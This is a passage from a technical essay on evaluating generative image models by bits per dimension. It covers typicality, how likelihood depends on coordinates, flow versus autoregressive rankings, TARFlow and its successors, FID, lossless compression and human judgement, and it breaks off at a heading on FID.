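*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image is the most likely one because the density is highest at the centre. But if the Gaussian has 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a sample differs from grey by about 1 in every value. It therefore lies about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, and this distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7. Every sample looks like noise, although the grey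 image has a density e^1,536 times as high as a typical sample's.

Samples stay so far out because volume shrinks faster than density rises toward the center. A thin shell at half the usual radius has a density about 2^1,662 times as high, but its volume is 2^3,072 times smaller, so a sample is about 2^1,410 times less likely to fall there.

Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, the images whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average over the distribution, the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues based a test on this, which flags a batch of images if its average log-likelihood is too high or too low. The test caught several cases where a simple threshold on likelihood had failed, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. It also can't detect a different kind of image that has the same likelihood.

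### Photographs vary far more than the Gaussian suggests

Under the Gaussian model, nearly all samples have about the same likelihood. The standard deviation of the log-likelihood is √(3,072/2) ≈ 39 nats per image, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Real images vary much more. The CIFAR-10 images that Jagwani and colleagues scored had a standard deviation of about 0.58 bits per dimension, roughly thirty times larger.

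Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, studied this variation in detail. They trained a network that outputs the log-density of an image in a single evaluation, so it could score all 50,000 ImageNet-64 test images, in greyscale, within seconds. The densities of the most and least likely images differed by a factor of about 10^14,000, equivalent to 11.4 bits per dimension. (For integer pixel values the range would probably be narrower, since a code length can't go below zero.)

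Despite this large ratio, the least likely images still appear in the dataset. Guth and colleagues explain that volume must compensate almost exactly for density. There are vastly more possible images of dense foliage than of a small object on a white background, so foliage can be common even though each particular foliage image is far less probable. Their results therefore show the same trade-off between density and volume as the Gaussian example, but not its single thin shell.

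The images with the highest densities showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Changing an image's brightness had little effect on its density, but raising the contrast lowered it. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave each image almost the same density, so the ranking does not depend on which photographs were used for training, though both networks could share a bias.

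Ranking real photographs by likelihood doesn't always put blurry ones first. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) shows the ImageNet-64 test images that its own model rates most and least likely, and describes the former as sharper and the latter as blurrier, with regular geometric patterns. This need not contradict the blurring experiment, which compared versions of the same photograph. A crisp object on an empty background can be both sharp and easy to encode. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks real ImageNet images within each category, using a score based on the log-density of the image with and without its category label. Among its hammerhead shark examples, the top images had simple compositions when the parameter ω was low, and included more complex scenes and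 more features typical of the category when ω was high. Both papers judge a small selection of images by eye.

### The ranking depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model that matched the true density would not fix the ranking, because density depends on how the data are represented. By the change-of-variables formula, an invertible change of representation lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. The images themselves stay the same, as does the probability of drawing an image from any given set.

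If the brightness v of a pixel is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, dark and bright pixels have equal density. If we store w = √v instead, the density of w is 2w, so a bright pixel with v = 0.81 has a density of 1.8 and a dark one with v = 0.01 has a density of 0.2. When every value in an image is independent and has this distribution, an image made entirely of the bright value has log₂ 9, or 3.17, fewer bits per dimension than one made entirely of the dark value. Storing v² would favour the dark image. Nothing about the photographs makes one of these formats the correct one for judging realism.

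Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates gives every image the same density. Another can give the images any chosen positive densities that vary continuously and stay above some minimum, even by stretching only one coordinate. They also show that two chosen points, one normal and one anomalous, can swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same.

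The argument applies directly to the continuous densities of flows and diffusion ODEs. An invertible relabelling doesn't change the probability of an integer-valued image, so the problem doesn't affect exact discrete likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that these likelihoods still depend on how the file format divides the world into distinct images, for example through its resolution and number of colour levels.

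### Probability and realism

Discrete probability also has problems as a measure of realism. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) considers a program that simulates tosses of a coin very slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug.

Typicality doesn't solve this. If the coin is fair, every sequence has the same probability, so the typical set contains all of them, including the one with only heads. In the Gaussian example, an image belongs to the typical set if it is the right distance from grey. Changing the contrast can put any picture with some variation at that distance, whether or not it looks like noise. Theis concludes that both measures describe how probable x is if it came from P, when we want to know whether it did.

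Answering that requires a comparison with other possible sources. Theis proposes the quantity

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A high value means that x has a much shorter description than P provides, which suggests that something other than P produced it. For 3,072 fair coin tosses, −log₂ P(x) is always 3,072. A program that prints 3,072 heads is very short, so U is close to 3,072. A sequence from a real coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so U is near zero.

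This measure also detects blank images. The Glow model assigns a constant image 0.589 bits per dimension, or about 1,809 bits in total. That is low for a CIFAR-10 image but far more than this one needs, since one 24-bit colour and an instruction to repeat it would describe it completely. No algorithm can compute K in general, so U can only be approximated. Theis points out that the method of Serrà and colleagues is one such approximation, with the compressed file size in place of K.

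### Comparing models instead of images

These findings undermine the use of likelihood to rank single images. They don't by themselves make average bits per dimension a bad test of a model, because the average is used to compare different models on the same images. The code length of a single image x is the model's error on x plus −log₂ P(x), which no model can change and which is large for foliage and small for a blank wall. Differences in this term can outweigh differences in the model's error when one model scores two images, but the term cancels when two models score the same image, just as the entropy does in the average.

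The difference between two models' log-densities at a given image also doesn't depend on the coordinates used to represent it, because changing them adds the same amount to both. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for anomaly detection partly for this reason.

The house numbers in SVHN show the difference between comparing one model's scores on two datasets and comparing two models' scores on the same dataset. The CIFAR-10 model scored 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, much lower than its 3.464 on CIFAR-10, but a Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 on the same house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model therefore needed about 1,020 more bits per SVHN image. Comparing the two models' averages on SVHN correctly shows which one fits house numbers better.

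The cancellation occurs only with real test images. If someone used a trained model to grade other generators' output, a generator that produced only flat colours could score around 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow model, far better than real photographs.

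## Is it fair to rank autoregressive and flow-based models by this score?

Bits per dimension can fairly rank autoregressive and flow-based models as predictors of images, if readers allow for the fact that a flow's reported score is an upper bound and may be higher than its true score. It doesn't measure how good a model's generated images are or how long they take to generate. From 2016 to 2021, researchers compared the two families largely by this score, and autoregressive models usually did better. A model that belongs to both families has since beaten the scores from those years, and flow developers now compete mainly on FID.

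The table is a historical record, and diffusion models have since reached lower scores on all three datasets. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (Chen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) collected most of the flow scores, and *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the two Transformers. The PixelRNN entry is the best recurrent network from van den Oord and colleagues.

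| Year | Model | Family | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | PixelRNN | Autoregressive | 3.00 | 3.86 | – |
| 2017 | Real NVP | Flow | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| 2017 | PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 2.92 | – | – |
| 2018 | Glow | Flow | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| 2019 | Flow++ | Flow | 3.08 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| 2019 | Residual Flow | Flow | 3.28 | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| 2019 | Sparse Transformer | Autoregressive | – | – | 3.44 |
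| 2021 | Routing Transformer | Autoregressive | – | – | 3.43 |

Flow-based models improved quickly but stayed behind autoregressive models. On CIFAR-10, Flow++ trails the older PixelCNN++ by 0.16 bits per dimension, or about 490 bits per image. On ImageNet-32, it only matched PixelRNN's score from three years earlier. On ImageNet-64, it trails the Routing Transformer by 0.26 bits per dimension, or almost 3,200 bits per image.

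### The case for a single ranking

Autoregressive models and flows both train by maximising likelihood, and their developers report the score on images held out from training. In both families, the score measures a code length for the same pixels. Researchers don't have to add artificial noise to a generator's output and estimate a likelihood afterwards, as they did with GANs.

A discrete autoregressive model has an exact score, whereas a flow's score is an upper bound on the bits per dimension of the discrete model it implies. The main error in the comparison can therefore only make the flow look worse than it is. If the flow has the lower score, its true lead is at least as large as the reported one. If it has the higher score, the bound may account for some of the gap. Someone who wants to compress images can use the bound directly, because bits-back coding with flows achieves roughly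 that code length.

### How much of the gap comes from dequantization?

PixelCNN++ allows a rough comparison. When its developers retrained it with uniform noise, which put it under roughly the same conditions as a flow, its CIFAR-10 score worsened from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension. That is no better than Flow++'s score, so PixelCNN++ loses its lead under these conditions.

The 0.16 may not all be measurement error. Of the 0.19 that PixelCNN++ lost, only the part due to slack in the bound is unfair to flows. The rest comes from the harder task of fitting a smooth density to integers, which is a real disadvantage of continuous models. Without a separate estimate of the two parts, we can say only that the table overstates the gap by up to about 0.2. Flow++ already removes some of the slack by using learned noise.

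Comparisons among flows have the same problem. Chen and colleagues set aside scores with learned noise to compare network designs on equal terms. They list Flow++ with uniform noise at 3.29 on CIFAR-10 and their Residual Flow at 3.28. But Ho and colleagues also measured 3.29 for this version of Flow++ after 400 epochs, before training had converged. A fully trained version would probably have scored lower, so Residual Flow's lead of 0.01 is weak evidence for its design.

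Some flows add an error of their own because they only estimate the density. Each layer of a Residual Flow computes y = x + g(x), where g is a network whose output always changes by less than its input does. This restriction makes the layer invertible without the special structure of a coupling layer, but the log-determinant becomes an infinite series,

log det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …,

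where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. An earlier model called i-ResNet stopped after a fixed number of terms. In one dimension with J = 0.5, the true value is ln 1.5, or 0.405, while the first term alone gives 0.5, so the density looks 10% too high. Repeated over thousands of dimensions, such errors can become enormous, and training can exploit them. When Chen and colleagues trained a larger i-ResNet on CIFAR-10, its estimated score fell below 0.8 bits per dimension within 50 epochs, while its actual score swung about above 3.66.

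Residual Flows avoid this bias with a "Russian roulette" estimator, which stops the series at a random point n and computes

Σₖ Δₖ / P(N ≥ k), for k from 1 to n.

Here Δₖ is the k-th term and P(N ≥ k) is the probability that the computation reaches it. A term reached only a quarter of the time is multiplied by four when it is reached, so the average equals the sum of the full series. For the published scores, Chen and colleagues computed 20 terms and used the random method only for the remainder, which left a negligible random error.

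### Sampling cost

An autoregressive network can score a CIFAR-10 image in one parallel pass, but it needs 3,072 sequential steps to generate one. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, it needs 196,608. Shirvani notes that this slowness led developers to generate compressed codes instead of pixels.

A flow such as Glow takes about as long to generate an image as to score one, because a single pass back through its layers produces all the pixels together. The coupling layers are easy to invert, and Kingma and Dhariwal give explicit inverses for the other layers too. Inverting the normalisation layer means subtracting an offset and dividing by a scale, and inverting the channel-mixing layer means multiplying by the inverse of its matrix.

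Bits per dimension does not measure sampling time. Two models with the same score could differ a thousandfold in the time they need to generate an image, and a developer might reasonably accept a worse score for the faster one. Ranking by score alone favours models that gain accuracy by making many predictions in sequence, since computing the score never requires running that sequence.

### When FID reverses the order

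Chen and colleagues wrote that CIFAR-10 samples from their Residual Flow were more globally coherent than those from PixelCNN and Flow++, "even though our likelihood is worse". They also compared FIDs but did not list bpd beside them, so the table adds the published bpd scores.

| Model | Family | CIFAR-10 bpd | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | Autoregressive | 3.14 (original version) | 65.93 |
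| i-ResNet | Flow | 3.45 | 65.01 |
| Glow | Flow | 3.35 | 46.90 |
| Residual Flow | Flow | 3.28 | 46.37 |
| WGAN-GP | GAN | none | 36.40 |

Among the three flows, a better score goes with a better FID. PixelCNN has the best score but the worst FID, though the two figures come from different networks. The score of 3.14 is for the original convolutional model, while the FID is for Gated PixelCNN, a later version with a modified architecture. Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos (2018), in *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling*, trained that later version and chose its settings by FID, but they don't report its bpd. Its bpd would have to be far worse than the original's to change the order, so the later version probably also has the best score and the worst FID, but this hasn't been measured directly.

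Ostrovski and colleagues used this PixelCNN as a baseline for a model they call PixelIQN, which keeps its network but changes the output layer and the loss. Instead of a softmax over 256 values, PixelIQN has a single output for each colour value, and it receives a random number τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. It learns with the quantile regression loss,

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u > 0, and (τ − 1)u otherwise,

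where u is the true value minus the output. If τ is 0.9, an output 10 levels too low costs 9 and an output 10 levels too high costs 1. The best output is then the level that the true value stays below 90% of the time. When τ is uniformly random, the outputs follow the predicted distribution.

PixelCNN's likelihood loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the exact true colour value, not on how close the remaining probability is to that value. If the true value is 128, probability placed on 127 counts no more than probability placed on 12.

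| Dataset | PixelCNN FID | PixelIQN FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.93 | 49.46 |
| ImageNet-32 | 40.51 | 26.56 |
| ImageNet-32, with class labels | 33.27 | 22.99 |

On CIFAR-10, PixelIQN also needed about a third as many training updates to reach the FID of the fully trained PixelCNN. On ImageNet-32, a 15-layer PixelIQN reached an FID of 37.62, better than the 20-layer PixelCNN. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective, as well as limited capacity, had held PixelCNN back.

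Their experiment closes most of the FID gap between PixelCNN and Glow, which suggests that predicting one value at a time did not by itself cause PixelCNN's poor samples. The loss can't be the whole explanation either, because Glow was also trained on likelihood and reached a better FID with worse bits per dimension. Chen and colleagues suspect that residual layers suit images better than coupling or autoregressive layers.

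PixelIQN doesn't belong in a bpd ranking because it is trained without a likelihood. In principle, one could recover the density at each colour value in a test image by finding the τ that produces that value and taking the reciprocal of the rate at which the output changes with τ there. Ostrovski and colleagues considered this too inefficient for training, but possibly useful for examining a trained model.

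### Sampling at a lower temperature

Published pictures from a flow often don't come from the distribution that was scored. Kingma and Dhariwal generated their most attractive face images by drawing the noise from a Gaussian with a standard deviation below 1, a technique called reduced-temperature sampling. It removes artefacts and makes pictures smoother, but reduces variety.

We can estimate what the cooler distribution would score. Suppose that the flow maps real test images to values with the same average squared size as standard Gaussian noise. Scoring these values under the narrower Gaussian then changes bits per dimension by

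log₂ T + (1/T² − 1) / (2 ln 2).

Scoring Glow at temperature T = 0.7 instead of T = 1 would add about 0.24 bits per dimension. Its CIFAR-10 score would rise from 3.35 to roughly 3.59, which is worse than Real NVP's 3.49, though its pictures might look better. At T = 0.5 the increase would be about 1.16. When a paper reports the score at T = 1 but shows pictures sampled at T = 0.7, the score and the pictures describe different distributions.

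Cooling the noise is not the same as cooling the distribution of images. A properly cooled image distribution would be proportional to q(x)^(1/T²), which favours images that were already probable. A flow's density is the Gaussian density of f(x) times a determinant, and narrowing the Gaussian raises only the first factor to the power 1/T². The two procedures agree only if the determinant is the same for every image, but it varies in general flows. When Chen and colleagues cooled the noise of a Residual Flow trained on faces, the samples drifted towards black hair and black backgrounds.

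An autoregressive model can lower its temperature too, by sharpening each conditional distribution before drawing a value. Its samples then also come from a different distribution than the one scored, so a fair comparison of samples requires reporting the temperature for both models.

### TARFlow, an autoregressive flow

The contest assumes that a model is either autoregressive or a flow, but it can be both. TARFlow, which Zhai and colleagues at Apple introduced in December 2024, divides an image into square patches and passes them through a series of blocks. In each block, a Transformer reads the patches in order and transforms patch xᵢ into

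zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ),

where the shift μᵢ and the log-scale αᵢ depend only on the patches before it. The first patch stays as it is. The block is easy to invert one patch at a time, and its log-determinant is minus the sum of all the αᵢ, so TARFlow is a flow. Running a single block backwards gives xᵢ = μᵢ + exp(αᵢ) · zᵢ. With Gaussian zᵢ, this is an autoregressive model that predicts a mean and a width for every value in the next patch.

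One such block is a poor image model, with an FID of 267. TARFlow stacks eight of these blocks and reverses the order of the patches between them, so information can travel in both directions.

The overlap extends beyond this architecture, because any autoregressive model of continuous values becomes a flow if we replace each value with the probability of a smaller value, given the earlier ones. If PixelIQN's output always rises with τ, it applies the inverse of such a mapping when it turns random τ into colour values. The old ranking therefore compared particular designs, mainly autoregressive models with discrete outputs and flows with coupling layers, more than it compared two separate principles.

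TARFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet-64, against 3.69 for Flow++, 3.43 for the Routing Transformer and 3.20 for the best diffusion-type model in the same comparison. Zhai and colleagues used ordinary uniform noise, so 2.99 is an upper bound, and the lead of 0.44 over the Routing Transformer, about 5,400 bits per image, is if anything understated. W-PCDM, a diffusion cascade also from 2024, reports 2.95, so TARFlow led overall only briefly, if at all. Training TARFlow took 32 A100 graphics processors, and the comparison includes no autoregressive pixel model of the same age trained with the same compute. It therefore shows that flows can predict images very well, but not that they would beat an equally modern discrete model.

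TARFlow also lacks the fast sampling of earlier flows. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels, a 64 by 64 image has 1,024 patches, and inverting eight blocks takes about 8,200 sequential steps. Generating each colour value separately would take 12,288 steps. A batch of 32 images took about two minutes on one A100. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the autoregressive layers with coupling layers, using similar training compute, FID rose from 25.3 to 50.3, so the sequential steps seem to improve the images.

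### Better samples from noisier training images

TARFlow gets its excellent score when trained with uniform dequantization noise, but when Zhai and colleagues tried to sample from models trained this way, they ran into constant numerical problems and got no sensible images. To generate usable images, they had to train with much more noise, and with Gaussian rather than uniform noise. The best standard deviation was around 0.05 for pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, or 6.4 colour levels, compared with about 0.3 levels for uniform noise.

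They suggest that narrow noise forces the flow to transform its input in extreme ways. In a direction where real images hardly vary, almost all the variation comes from the added noise, and the flow has to stretch it until it looks like standard Gaussian noise. That takes a factor of about 440 for uniform noise but only 20 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They also point out that the flow's inverse is trained on a finite set of images but has to work for any Gaussian input. More noise spreads the training images out, so fewer inputs are far from those covered in training.

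Two models with the same architecture, both trained on ImageNet-64 without class labels, used different noise for different goals. One was trained with uniform noise for likelihood and scored 2.99 bits per dimension. The other was trained with larger Gaussian noise for sample quality and reached an FID of 18.42, but it has no comparable score because its density describes noisy images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6.4 colour levels has an entropy of about 4.7 bits per dimension, so even a perfect model of these noisy images would score at least 4.7.

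The second model's raw samples are noisy too, so TARFlow cleans each sample y with one more step,

x̂ = y + σ² ∇ log q(y),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is Tweedie's formula, which gives the average clean image that could have produced y if the model's density is accurate. Its output follows a different distribution from the flow's own samples, and the flow's density says nothing direct about it.

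Guidance moves the sampler further from the trained model. For a model with class labels, it compares the μ and α predicted with the label to those predicted without it, and pushes them further in the direction of the label. In one experiment, guidance lowered FID from 25.3 to 5.7. The best TARFlow for ImageNet-64 combined the larger noise, denoising and guidance, and reached an FID of 2.66. Guided predictions still depend only on earlier patches, so the guided sampler is itself an autoregressive flow. It is therefore possible to compute its density before the denoising step, though Zhai and colleagues did not report it.

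In the TARFlow experiments that kept the noise level fixed, loss and FID fell together, both during training and across models with different numbers of blocks and layers. Likelihood is a useful guide for improving a TARFlow once someone has chosen the noise level, but not for choosing the level, because each level defines a different set of images to predict.

### The noise dilemma

In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that no single noise level works well, a problem they call the noise dilemma. With too little noise, training is unstable and the pictures have rich texture but poor overall structure. More noise improves the structure but makes the denoised pictures blurry.

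The blur follows from Tweedie's formula, which gives the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a noisy pixel could equally well have started at 100 or 200, the average is 150, a value the clean pixel never had. When noise hides the exact position of an edge, averaging over the possible positions blurs the edge. More noise leaves more clean images possible, which makes their average smoother.

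Their model, iTARFlow, released in April 2026, trains one network on a whole range of noise levels. To generate a picture, it first produces a very noisy image patch by patch. For ImageNet-64 the noise at this stage has a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 38 colour levels, and at 256 by 256 pixels it is 0.7, or about 90 levels. The model then removes the noise gradually by following

dx/dt = −t ∇ log q(x, t)

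from the high noise level t down to 0.01. Because it takes small steps and re-estimates the direction after each one, it can settle on one sharp image instead of the average of many. Five steps already gave good-looking pictures, and ten were enough for the best FID.

An experiment on ImageNet-64 isolates the effect of denoising. A small TARFlow trained at a noise level of 0.3 had an FID of 5.22 with single-step denoising. When a separately trained iTARFlow denoised the same model's output instead, FID fell to 2.08, almost the same as the 2.05 of iTARFlow on its own. The flow had already learned good structure, and most of its poor FID came from the final denoising stage. The larger iTARFlow models reached FIDs of 1.68 on ImageNet-64, 2.44 at 128 by 128 pixels and 3.32 at 256 by 256.

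iTARFlow still trains entirely on likelihood, but it maximises a weighted average of the likelihoods of images at different noise levels. Kingma and Gao found a similar average inside many diffusion objectives, so flows and diffusion models have come closer together here too. Chen and colleagues report no bits per dimension for iTARFlow. Both of its stages are invertible in principle, and adding the volume change along the denoising path to the flow's density would give a likelihood for nearly clean images. That calculation would be expensive, and it would also have to include the guidance that iTARFlow applies in its first stage.

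Likelihood and average FID would both describe some remaining flaws poorly. Among 50,000 generated pictures, Chen and colleagues found some with completely black backgrounds and an excess of blurry ones. The blurry pictures tended to be distorted in the bottom right corner, where generation begins and the model has no earlier patches to rely on.

### Flows that compete on FID

Most other recent flows no longer model pixels. The table gives FIDs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with guidance where the model uses it. For comparison, the best diffusion and autoregressive models in these papers reach FIDs of 1.1 to 1.3.

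| Model | Year | FID | What the flow's density describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARFlow | 2024 | 5.56 | Noisy pixels |
| STARFlow | 2025 | 2.40 | A latent code |
| BiFlow | 2025 | 2.39 | A latent code; the generator itself has no density |
| SimFlow | 2025 | 1.91 | A latent code |
| iTARFlow | 2026 | 3.32 | Noisy pixels |
| MIMFlow | 2026 | 2.50 | A latent code |
| SRC-Flow | 2026 | 1.65 | Compressed features |

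STARFlow applies TARFlow's approach to the latent code of an autoencoder. Any likelihood computed with such a model is for the code, so the model can't be included in the earlier ranking of pixel models. In *MIMFlow*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain the move away from pixels by arguing that strict invertibility makes a flow spend its capacity on low-level detail. Their flow learns the distribution of a code computed from partly hidden images, and a separate decoder adds the texture. They evaluate the model by FID and similar measures of sample quality, and by how well the code predicts an image's class.

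BiFlow uses completely separate networks for scoring and generation. In *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) first train an improved TARFlow by likelihood to turn latent codes into noise. They then train a second network to turn noise back into images, without requiring it to be an exact inverse. This second network can process all patches at once, so generation takes one pass instead of thousands of sequential steps. For models of about the same size, this cut the time per image from 65 to 0.29 milliseconds on their hardware, or from about 66 to 1.6 milliseconds with the autoencoder's decoder included.

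The learned, approximate inverse also produces better pictures than the exact one. Without guidance, its samples had an FID of 36.93, compared with 44.46 for the exact inverse. Only the exact inverse samples from the distribution whose likelihood the first network computes. Lu and colleagues think the learned inverse does better because it is trained to reconstruct real images, so it does not have to repeat the flow's mistakes. It can also be trained with a perceptual loss, which accounts for most of the later improvement to an FID of 2.39. FID may overstate that gain somewhat, because both it and the perceptual loss rely on features from an image-recognition network. The paper's main comparisons use FID and the Inception Score, not bits per dimension.

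*SRC-Flow* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the best FID in the table, but it reports likelihood in nats per dimension of compressed image features. Jiang, Bao and colleagues compress the features that the vision network DINOv2 computes for an image from 768 channels to 32, then train a flow on the result. This flow reaches 0.409 nats per dimension, against 0.850 for a flow on the full features. As they acknowledge, these are not likelihoods of images, because the decoders that turn features back into pixels aren't invertible. Changing the number of channels also changes what the flow has to predict, so the figures don't strictly rank even their own models.

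With that caution, their results show where guidance enters. The negative log-likelihood per dimension was lowest with 8 or 16 channels, while the best FID came with 32. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat likelihood as a sign of how easily the flow can fit the features, and don't use it as a substitute for measuring samples. But the best FID in question is the one with guidance:

| Channels | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
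|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.94 | 3.53 |
| 8 | 7.23 | 2.12 |
| 16 | 7.84 | 1.69 |
| 32 | 8.40 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 9.78 | 1.97 |

Without guidance, 8 channels gave the best FID and 16 the second best, and these two sizes also had the lowest negative log-likelihood. Likelihood and sample quality therefore agreed when the samples came from the distribution that likelihood measures, and disagreed only after guidance changed that distribution.

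## When is bits per dimension the right measure, and what should accompany it?

Bits per dimension is the right main measure when people use a model for its probabilities, as in lossless compression and density estimation. It is also useful for monitoring training because it takes little compute. For a model meant to generate images, it can at most supplement measures computed from the generated images.

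### Lossless compression

When a model is used for compression, a lower score means smaller files, whatever the saved bits describe. An entropy coder uses the model's probabilities to encode the image as a file. Arithmetic coding, for example, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it once per colour value, in proportion to that value's probability. If an image had only two values, with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval would be 1/32 wide, and specifying a number inside it would take about log₂ 32, or 5, bits. For a whole image, the final width is Q(x), and the file is less than two bits longer than −log₂ Q(x).

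Many recent codecs use asymmetric numeral systems (ANS), which store the message as one very large integer. Encoding a value with probability p multiplies the integer by about 1/p, which adds log₂(1/p) binary digits. Decoding reverses these steps, so the last value encoded is the first decoded.

VAEs need an extra trick because nobody can compute their exact Q(x). Bits-back coding gets around this in three steps, where r(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes and q(z) the model's own:

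1. The sender takes bits already in the message and decodes them as if they stood for a code z drawn from r(z|x). This removes −log₂ r(z|x) bits.
2. The sender encodes the image given the code, which adds −log₂ Q(x|z) bits.
3. The sender encodes the code, which adds −log₂ q(z) bits.

The receiver decodes z and then x, computes r(z|x) from x, and uses it to recover the bits the sender used to choose z. Those bits can encode the previous image, so only the first image in a batch needs extra bits. The average net code length is the variational bound.

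In the earlier toy VAE, an image took 3 bits under code A and 10 under code B, plus 1 bit to name the code. If the encoder picks A or B with equal probability, the sender borrows 1 bit and adds either 4 or 11, so the message grows by 6.5 bits on average. The best encoder picks A 128 times in 129. The sender then borrows 0.01 bits and adds 4 for A, or borrows 7.01 and adds 11 for B. Either way, the message grows by 3.99 bits, the exact code length.

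A flow has no random code, so Ho and colleagues added one by sampling from a small Gaussian around f(x), shaped by the flow's matrix of derivatives. The excess code length shrinks with the square of the Gaussian's width, so a narrow Gaussian makes it negligible. The computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions for an arbitrary flow, reaching about 29 billion operations for a CIFAR-10 image, but only linearly for coupling layers.

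Practical codecs have to meet requirements that bits per dimension doesn't measure. *PerLIC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding can fail if a single entry in a probability table differs between the encoder and decoder, and that floating-point results vary between devices. Its decoder therefore uses only integer arithmetic. The decoder is a small autoregressive network that runs on an ordinary processor, and the encoder adjusts it to each image and stores the adjustments in the file. The table gives file sizes for 250 images from seven test sets.

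| Codec | Bits per dimension | Decoding time per image | Decoder hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG XL | 2.787 | 0.055 s | 8 CPU cores |
| PerLIC, small | 2.553 | 0.056 s | 8 CPU cores |
| PerLIC, large | 2.462 | 0.233 s | 8 CPU cores |
| CALLIC | 2.482 | 2.78 s | GPU |
| ArIB-BPS | 2.569 | 22.16 s | GPU |

The small version of PerLIC produces files 8.4% smaller than JPEG XL's and takes about as long to decode them. ArIB-BPS has nearly the same score but takes about 400 times as long as the small PerLIC. In a test without the per-image adjustments, the actual files were only 0.06% larger than the theoretical code length, a difference of less than 0.002 bits per dimension.

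Some savings in bits per dimension are unrelated to what the pictures show. In the Kodak test photographs, an old colour conversion left only a few possible blue values for each combination of red and green. Exploiting this made the files 12.2% smaller, saving about 0.33 bits per dimension, but it would not make a generator's pictures look better.

### Density estimation and training curves

Bits per dimension also suits people who need the probabilities themselves, for instance to fill in missing pixels. The score includes the KL divergence, which is the average error in the model's log-probabilities, so reducing that divergence makes them more accurate. Users should still test the model on their own task, since the improvement may be in detail that the task ignores.

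During training, researchers can compute the loss on held-out images without generating the thousands of pictures that FID needs. If the held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to overfit. Comparisons within one run are safe because the dataset, the noise and the bound stay the same. But researchers can't base every design choice on the loss, because a model sized for the lowest loss can't be ideal for both generation and classification. Yan and colleagues found that, as compute grows, the training data must grow three to five times faster in the best setup for generation than in the best setup for classification.

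### Copied and missing images

Bits per dimension on held-out images catches simple copying, which some sample measures reward. A lookup table of training images would have infinite bits per dimension on new photographs, but it could still get a good FID. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, computed the FID of real ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them. A set of 10,000 got 4.13, and a set of 50,000, about 4% of the training images, got 0.85. The second score beats every generator in their comparison except four whose training directly minimised a Fréchet distance.

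The score also gets worse if the model can't encode some kind of image. If 1% of test images each take one extra bit per dimension, the average rises by 0.01. The score worsens very little, though, if the model can encode a kind of image but almost never generates it. The model in the earlier example that generated sunsets and hardly any portraits had a KL divergence of 3.98 bits per image, or 0.0013 bits per dimension at CIFAR-10's size.

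Memorisation can go undetected in the same way, as in the earlier mixture of a lookup table and an ordinary model. If the table held exact copies of the training images, comparing training and test scores would expose them, because the training score would be far too good. If the copies were shifted by two pixels, they would no longer help to encode the originals, so comparing the scores would not reveal the memorisation.

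### Human judgement

Most measures of sample quality are cheaper substitutes for asking people. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested how good these substitutes are. The researchers generated images with 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, and paid more than 1,000 people to label single images as real or generated. They ranked the models by the share of images that people labelled wrongly. Diffusion models had the highest error rates, and hence the most convincing images, on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs.

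People can still tell newer models' images from real photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who chose between two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class. Even the best generator lost to real photographs. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, and Stein and colleagues had criticised judgements of whole sets because one bad picture can decide the vote.

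Human raters don't notice copying, and they can't judge variety when they see one image at a time. The lookup table would therefore do as well as real photographs in the single-image test.

### What FID gets wrong

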